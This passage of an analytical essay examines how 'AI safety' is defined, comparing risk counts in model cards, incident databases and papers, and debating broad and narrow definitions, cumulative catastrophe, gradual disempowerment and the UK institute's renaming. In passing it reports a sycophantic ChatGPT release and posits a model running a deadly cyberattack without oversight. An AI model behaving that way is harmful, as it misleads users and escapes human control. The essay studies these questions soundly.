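| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see while building a model, such as wrong answers and skewed data. They rarely wrote about fraud, which depends on what somebody else does with the model later. That omission is understandable for a hobbyist who adapts a language model and can hardly foresee a deepfake scam, but large companies post model cards there too.

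The developers' column also overstates how much thought went into the cards, because Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks for this comparison, including those that developers had copied from one card to another. On average, each distinct risk appeared about 13 times.

Researchers gave slow harms, such as inequality and loss of human agency, far more space than developers did, and more than the incidents seemed to justify. Rao and colleagues did not conclude that the researchers were wrong, because slow harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news.

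### What becomes an incident

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases. Two researchers read the reports and, for each incident, recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every failure that seemed to have contributed. When a report was unclear about what had happened, they assumed the worst case.

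Impersonation and identity theft came up 108 times and political manipulation 95 times, while overreliance and addiction each came up once. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, and most incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

These counts don't establish that addiction to chatbots was a hundredth as common as impersonation. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden". A person gradually ceasing to see friends doesn't fit that definition. Li and colleagues also suspected that the press over-reported sensational subjects such as deepfakes, while companies had no reason to publicize problems they found in their own testing. They chose not to guess at long-term effects, which kept their coding consistent but left out most cumulative harm.

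In the October 2026 study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues recorded overreliance or misleading humanlike design as the main failure in 146 of 1,331 cases (11 percent), and addiction or compulsive use as the harm in 79 (6 percent). In Li and colleagues' data, the share was 0.2 percent for each of the two harms.

Some of the difference may be real, since children may be more vulnerable, and companion chatbots had become much more popular by 2026. But the methods also differ. Jiao and colleagues included other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos, and added categories for dependence because general lists fitted such cases badly. They also took 1,143 of their incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Li and colleagues had avoided that monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. Looking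 for dependence in a wider set of reports will turn up more cases, even if dependence has not increased.

Sexualized images and sexual exploitation were still far more common in the data on children, with 447 cases combined. Jiao and colleagues warned against reading these counts as a ranking of what harms children most. Events are more likely to make the news if they are acute, easy to describe and suitable for legal action. In one of their cases, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A reporter could confirm this within a day, but few could confirm that a teenager had become lonelier over a winter.

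Uneven press coverage can distort the counts in a database of incidents. Suppose a country has 100 deepfake scams in a year and 10,000 people who become seriously dependent on a chatbot. If the press reports half of the scams and one in 1,000 of the cases of dependence, a database built from press reports will contain 50 scams and 10 cases of dependence. Scams will look five times as common as dependence, when they are actually a hundredth as common. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so researchers can't simply correct for them.

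Slow harms do reach the databases when they end in a sudden event. The fourteen-year-old's relationship with a Character.AI chatbot was recorded as an incident because he died, and his mother's lawsuit documented the months before his death. Developers can therefore use the databases to confirm that a kind of harm occurs, and often to get ideas for a test, but not to estimate how common the harm is. The absence of recorded incidents in a category is not a reason to skip testing for it.

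### Definition, convenience or money?

Definitions, papers and tests often match, but this pattern could have several causes. Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts fit that explanation, but they also fit a preference for sudden harms over gradual ones. That preference would exclude much discrimination, but also emotional dependence, which affects people of every race.

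Convenience also explains a good deal. Researchers can study a model's internal workings or attack it without recruiting participants, and ethics papers also rely mostly on automated metrics. If academics had simply chosen their topics from the frameworks' lists, Silva should have found far more than 28 papers on scheming, control, dangerous abilities and biological risk. The frameworks may have influenced company testing more than conference papers, but none of these studies compared the two.

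The share of safety papers rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. The first frontier frameworks had appeared by then, but so had ChatGPT, new grants, new jobs and many models that academics could download and examine, so the timing doesn't show whether the frameworks caused the increase.

The fall in environmental reporting is the best evidence that priorities matter, because methods for measuring environmental impact were still available. But even this fall has more to do with a company's willingness to publish than with how it defines safety.

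A better study would follow one kind of harm while its official status changed. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and that July the European code required developers who signed its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Someone could count the tests for manipulation before and after each date and compare them with tests for a harm whose status stayed the same. Even then, the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, released between the two dates, might have drawn researchers to the subject regardless of the rules.

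## How wide should the definition be? The arguments, 2023–2026

Counts of papers and tests can show which harms a field studies, but not which ones it should study. Philosophers, engineers, journalists and ministers have argued about what should be studied since 2023, mostly in relation to AI. The argument is partly about money and influence. If bias counts as a safety problem, people who study bias can apply for safety grants and expect an invitation when a government consults safety experts.

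### The case for including every harm

The widest definition comes from *What Is AI Safety?* by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025). They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. They expect most researchers to agree when asked, but think two habits lead many to act otherwise.

People tend to narrow the definition of AI safety in two ways. One is to limit the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause, which treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and count only work that uses engineers' methods. The second approach would exclude even some of the best-known work on catastrophe, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license models according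 to the computing power used to train them.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition should explain what typical safety projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm.
2. Most technical projects study today's models and apply to harms of any size. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that their training data contained both.
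3. A community that chooses projects and experts by how much harm they would prevent will do better than one that rules some out in advance.
4. The definition should therefore cover all harm from AI and nothing else.

Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition mostly excludes work on legitimate power, justice for people already harmed, and ways for AI to improve political life, because such work does not mainly aim to reduce harm.

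The third premise assumes that people can tell which option is best. If they can, it is almost true by definition, because adding options can't make the best one worse. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can afford one of two projects. One will certainly prevent 1,000 deaths. The other has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, so it saves 5,000 lives on average and looks five times as good. If the chance is actually one in a million, it saves 50 lives on average and is a twentieth as good. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to rule out either figure. When merit is this hard to judge, researchers may fall back on what is easy to measure, as they did with toxicity scores.

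Harding and Kirk-Giannini responded to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose priority under their definition. They wrote that it would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, but would no longer get priority automatically. They suspected that it does not prevent more harm, which their opponents dispute, and gave no estimate.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical points are more persuasive. Two papers could report similar experiments on current models, and only the one with an added claim about future systems would count as safety research. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They wanted both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

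### The case for a narrow word

In March 2024, a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collected objections to a broad definition. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, wanted people to name their specific concern: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." He guessed that "safety" might already be stretched as far as it would go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about extinction for more than a decade, said that keeping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair were different problems and needed different names.

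Albergotti argued that no agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI, and that the people trying to keep bioweapons away from criminals should not also have to decide whether an image generator shows enough ethnic diversity. Work on bioweapons could also lose bipartisan support if conservatives came to associate "AI safety" with "woke AI". The argument is strongest if we add the premise that discrimination already has its own laws, courts and campaigners, while for years only a small group worried about extreme risks from AI.

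Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputed this history, telling Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms had always been broad and that the British government had recently tried to narrow it. Nelson also named wider harms that worried politicians of both parties, including damage to young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers. A wide definition therefore need not be partisan, though some of the items it includes will be.

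Albergotti compared AI safety with OSHA, which protects American workers from physical harm and does not have to prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. But the United States has another agency for workplace discrimination, so OSHA's narrow remit leaves no gap there. OSHA also rarely deals with strain injuries in warehouses, so a narrow remit doesn't guarantee good coverage of what falls within it. The shortage of attention is a good argument for giving separate teams separate tasks, but a weaker one for narrowing the word "safety", because a hospital can have one team for infections and another for falls and call both of them patient safety.

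### How the word has stretched

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examined the worry about stretching the meanings of words in more detail. The psychologist Nick Haslam had used "concept creep" to describe how the meanings of words about harm gradually widen. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later came to include milder acts, such as one-off or unintended ones, and new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online.

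As a baseline, Fearnley and Habli took a common definition from safety engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with this, "AI safety" has grown to include milder harms, such as low mood, and two new kinds of harm. One is social harm. The other is existential risk, which is awkward for anyone who wants to reserve the word for preventing extinction. (Extinction would obviously damage human health, so this part of the claim works better for futures in which people survive but lose control.)

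Fearnley and Habli found both benefits and drawbacks in a wider definition of safety. Engineers who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how those harms interact. A safety case also becomes clearer if its authors have to specify which harms they reduced, and for whom. But the wider definition has helped to divide researchers into factions. It could also become too vague to guide anyone, and it makes passing off a more capable model as a safer one easier.

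They did not say whether the change was good overall. They relied on selected definitions and policy documents instead of counting how people used the word over time. Their baseline also comes from a different profession, so some of the apparent creep may be two groups using the same word differently. They advise people to state which meaning they have in mind, which would take little effort and address much of Aguirre's complaint.

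### A proposal from York

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues at the University of York (2025) looked for a middle position in *Risk of What?*. They proposed adding psychological harm to safety assessments but leaving out "systemic" harm, such as discrimination, widespread misinformation and damage to democracy. Other researchers call roughly the same category social harm.

They supported the first half with cases of chatbots harming users and with social media law, such as Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". They proposed to count any emotional or mental suffering as harm, even passing frustration, but to call a system unsafe only if the risk of such harm was unacceptable. This proposal is less new than it may appear, because ISO had already listed mental stress as a hazard of personal care robots in 2014.

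To show how an assessment might work, they drew a bow-tie diagram, a standard engineering tool. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, in this case a chatbot producing toxic text. Possible causes go on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and consequences go on the right, such as major or minor psychological harm. The analyst then adds controls on both sides. More adversarial testing could prevent the event, and a limit on each person's use of the chatbot could reduce the damage.

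Fearnley and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out systemic harm. One was overload, as in Albergotti's argument. The other was that safety engineers have to identify, analyze and evaluate risks, and they can't do this with their methods for harms that take years to develop and depend on politics, culture and the economy.

This difficulty has more to do with the method than with the harm. Some social harms, such as discriminatory hiring, are fairly easy to test for, while some psychological harms are hard. Emotional dependence, for example, has no obvious event to put at the center of a bow-tie diagram.

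One of the York researchers' own examples makes the line even harder to draw. Dora is an automated assistant that telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. This burnout would build up slowly, depend on how a hospital divides its work, and affect people who need not be Dora's users. Fearnley and colleagues still counted it as a safety problem. If their methods can handle burnout, they can probably handle some systemic harms too.

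Methods can also change, as Fearnley and colleagues showed when they recalled that outside experts had helped safety engineers account for environmental damage. They recommended working with mental health professionals in the same way. Pollution often accumulates over years and depends heavily on government policy, so it shares many of the features that supposedly disqualify systemic harm as a safety problem. If a harm is excluded because nobody can yet analyze it, it makes sense to ask for better methods, because otherwise the exclusion may become permanent.

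*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates what existing methods can do. It traces a path in which AI becomes more capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. Drawing such a path isn't especially hard, but most of the possible controls concern how society adopts AI and supports people without work, which a model's developer can't decide.

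This supports a weaker version of the York proposal, close to Leveson's rule that designers are responsible only for what they control. A developer should not have to certify a model's future effects on employment before releasing it, but somebody should be analyzing them. Even the proponents of the York boundary have not settled it. Ibrahim Habli, one of the ten researchers, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He does not limit the kind of harm, and he mentions social harm as a possible result of a failure.

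### When the catastrophe is cumulative

People on both sides of this debate often assume that a catastrophe is sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord built this assumption into a definition of existential catastrophe that required one decisive event and excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently.

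Kasirzadeh illustrated this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos have destroyed people's trust in the news, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order or work together, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

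A simple calculation shows what this does to a rule that counts single events, such as California's threshold of $1 billion in damage from one incident. Suppose a society can absorb any shock of up to 100 units (the numbers are invented). Six AI-related disruptions a year each do $200 million of damage and reduce this capacity by 1, while repairs restore 2. After *t* years,

capacity = 100 − (6 − 2)*t*

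After 15 years the capacity is 40, so a shock of 50 is enough to make the society collapse. None of the 90 disruptions came near $1 billion. The rule may count the final shock if it is an AI cyberattack, but will miss everything that made it fatal. If the final shock is a storm, the rule will count nothing.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replied that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Another objection was that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answered that this complexity made the model more realistic, and proposed a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. That reply is only partly convincing, because a realistic model is of limited use until someone can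 tell when a society is nearing its threshold, and Kasirzadeh left that for later research. The 2040 scenario shows how a cumulative catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a catastrophe that may not need a final shock. Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, shop and strike, but also because these systems can't run without human work.
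2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this dependence.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that don't.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, because companies with more money can lobby governments and shape public opinion.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and eventually even to obtain food.

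Kulveit and colleagues pointed to states that live on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and tend to give them less say. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position to an oil state. It could share the money with everyone, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Even dictators have so far also needed soldiers, who can refuse orders to shoot.

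No AI system has to disobey anyone in this scenario, so every model could pass its safety tests. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures describe a whole society, so no developer could obtain them by testing a model before release. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing the outcome.

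The table shows how four rules would treat four invented cases. The answers are an interpretation.

| | Any harm from AI | Catastrophes only | York proposal | California's single-incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model carries out a cyberattack that kills thousands | Included | Included | Included | Included, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight |
| A chatbot makes a user's depression worse | Included | Left out | Included | Left out |
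| Hiring software marks down women | Included | Left out | Only the distress it causes | Left out |
| People slowly lose their influence over government | Included | Included, if a catastrophe can be gradual | Left out | Left out |

The last row is a problem for anyone who defends the single-incident rule as a way to concentrate on the worst outcomes, because permanent disempowerment would be among them. OpenAI's 2025 criteria, by contrast, accept a slow harm if it is irremediable, and Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment effectively would be. But it would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, at least until someone develops indicators like the ones Kulveit and colleagues propose.

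The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objected to both papers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argued that they treat technology as the driving force and leave out people who organize and resist. Including these people in the calculation above would mean much larger repairs. If they restored 6 units a year, the capacity would stay at 100.

Jedlička was right that the papers say too little about conflict, but went too far in claiming that they allow for no feedback that would slow the process. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues gave reasons why resistance might fail, such as that a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI. They disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether people would resist early enough, and Jedlička's historical comparisons can't settle that.

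The objection doesn't justify the single-incident rule either. Jedlička thought the mere expectation of very advanced AI might cause the greatest upheaval, just as a rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. A rule based on what a model did in one incident would miss that too.

If catastrophe can be cumulative, people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to study some social harms, which supports a wide definition. But this argument counts discrimination as a safety problem only if it might contribute to collapse. Someone who thinks discrimination matters because of what it does to the people who lose jobs or loans would want to include it even if it could never lead to collapse.

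### The argument about origins

A more hostile critique concerns the ideas behind the field. Timnit Gebru, who had left Google over the paper on stochastic parrots, and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in April 2024. *TESCREAL*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, spells out the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future, and supporters of several of the others hope that technology will transform human beings.

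Gebru and Torres argued that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost anything a person can) is rooted in the 20th-century eugenics movement. They said many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes were still widespread among the people building it. In their view, this leads those people to make systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while using talk of "safety" to "evade accountability".

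An idea's history doesn't decide whether it is true. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so whatever its testers believe about the far future. But an idea's history can affect which dangers people look for first and whose losses they count, as Gusfield found with drunk drivers. The critique is therefore more relevant to why a list of risks is short than to whether the risks on it are real.

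The accusation also treats safety researchers as more uniform than they are. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided the subject of superintelligence, although Ahmed and colleagues did find strong links between the AI safety community and effective altruism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in "Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides", warned against assuming that the field's founders had bad intentions or that everyone who works on safety is equally committed to strong longtermism. People on the other side make similar accusations. Yudkowsky, who said he was guessing, told Albergotti that bias researchers were probably widening the word "safety" to kill efforts to prevent extinction.

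Gebru and Torres ended by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they could develop safety procedures, instead of one system meant to do everything. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history. Most safety engineers would recognize it, because a safety case normally covers a given use in a given environment. The advice came after people had already begun using chatbots for many purposes, from homework to coping with grief, but companies can still apply it when they put a general model into a specific product.

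### Governments redraw the line

Governments have usually acted before theorists agreed on a definition. Wang (*Contesting AI Safety*, 2024) compared the White House's 2022 *Blueprint*, which included discrimination under safety, with SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang called safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. On this view, some vagueness is useful because a precise definition might have driven one of the groups away.

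In a speech in London during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's emphasis on existential risk. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that same month. According to Fearnley and Habli, the institute's founding document listed biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. Nelson still thought the institute's approach too narrow and too technical. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

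Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked in 2023 for a broad definition of AI safety, was one of the concerned experts. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticized the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and warned that advanced AI had security weaknesses of its own.

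The severity of the harms doesn't explain where the government drew the new line. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the institute would deal with serious risks with security implications. Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which usually harm people one at a time. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the government also set up a team on criminal misuse. A biased model can cost people as much money as fraud does, but it usually doesn't involve a criminal.

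The line was also less strict in practice than the announcement suggested. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government left open the possibility of danger from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them. Later that year, the institute's researchers helped run the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, which examined emotional attachment and had little to do with crime. Still, the name and the announcement give people outside the institute less reason to offer it a good test for bias.

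### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with their differences. The researchers can attack each other, avoid the subject, share a conference while working separately, or look for problems both groups can work on while being open about where they disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended the last, which they called "critical bridging", and did not try to merge the two communities or reconcile their values.

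To find such problems, the researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from two conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and from lists of work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to group the papers by vocabulary and topic, then classified the risks and remedies described in the abstracts.

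Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already happened, and safety papers with what future models might do. Researchers in both fields worried about a lack of transparency, irreproducible results, and weak governance. This overlap is encouraging but not very specific, since researchers in most branches of computing could raise the first two concerns. The selection of papers may also have exaggerated the differences, because many of the safety papers came from AI companies and other laboratories, while all the ethics papers came from academic conferences.

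Removing dangerous text from training data is a good candidate for a problem that safety and ethics researchers could share, because each side would need the other's results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example suggests that the same filter could reduce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. But detoxification experiments in 2021 showed that a filter can also make a model worse at African American English. Safety researchers could measure how much dangerous knowledge remains after filtering, ethics researchers could check which groups of users get worse answers, and neither group would have to change its definition of safety first.
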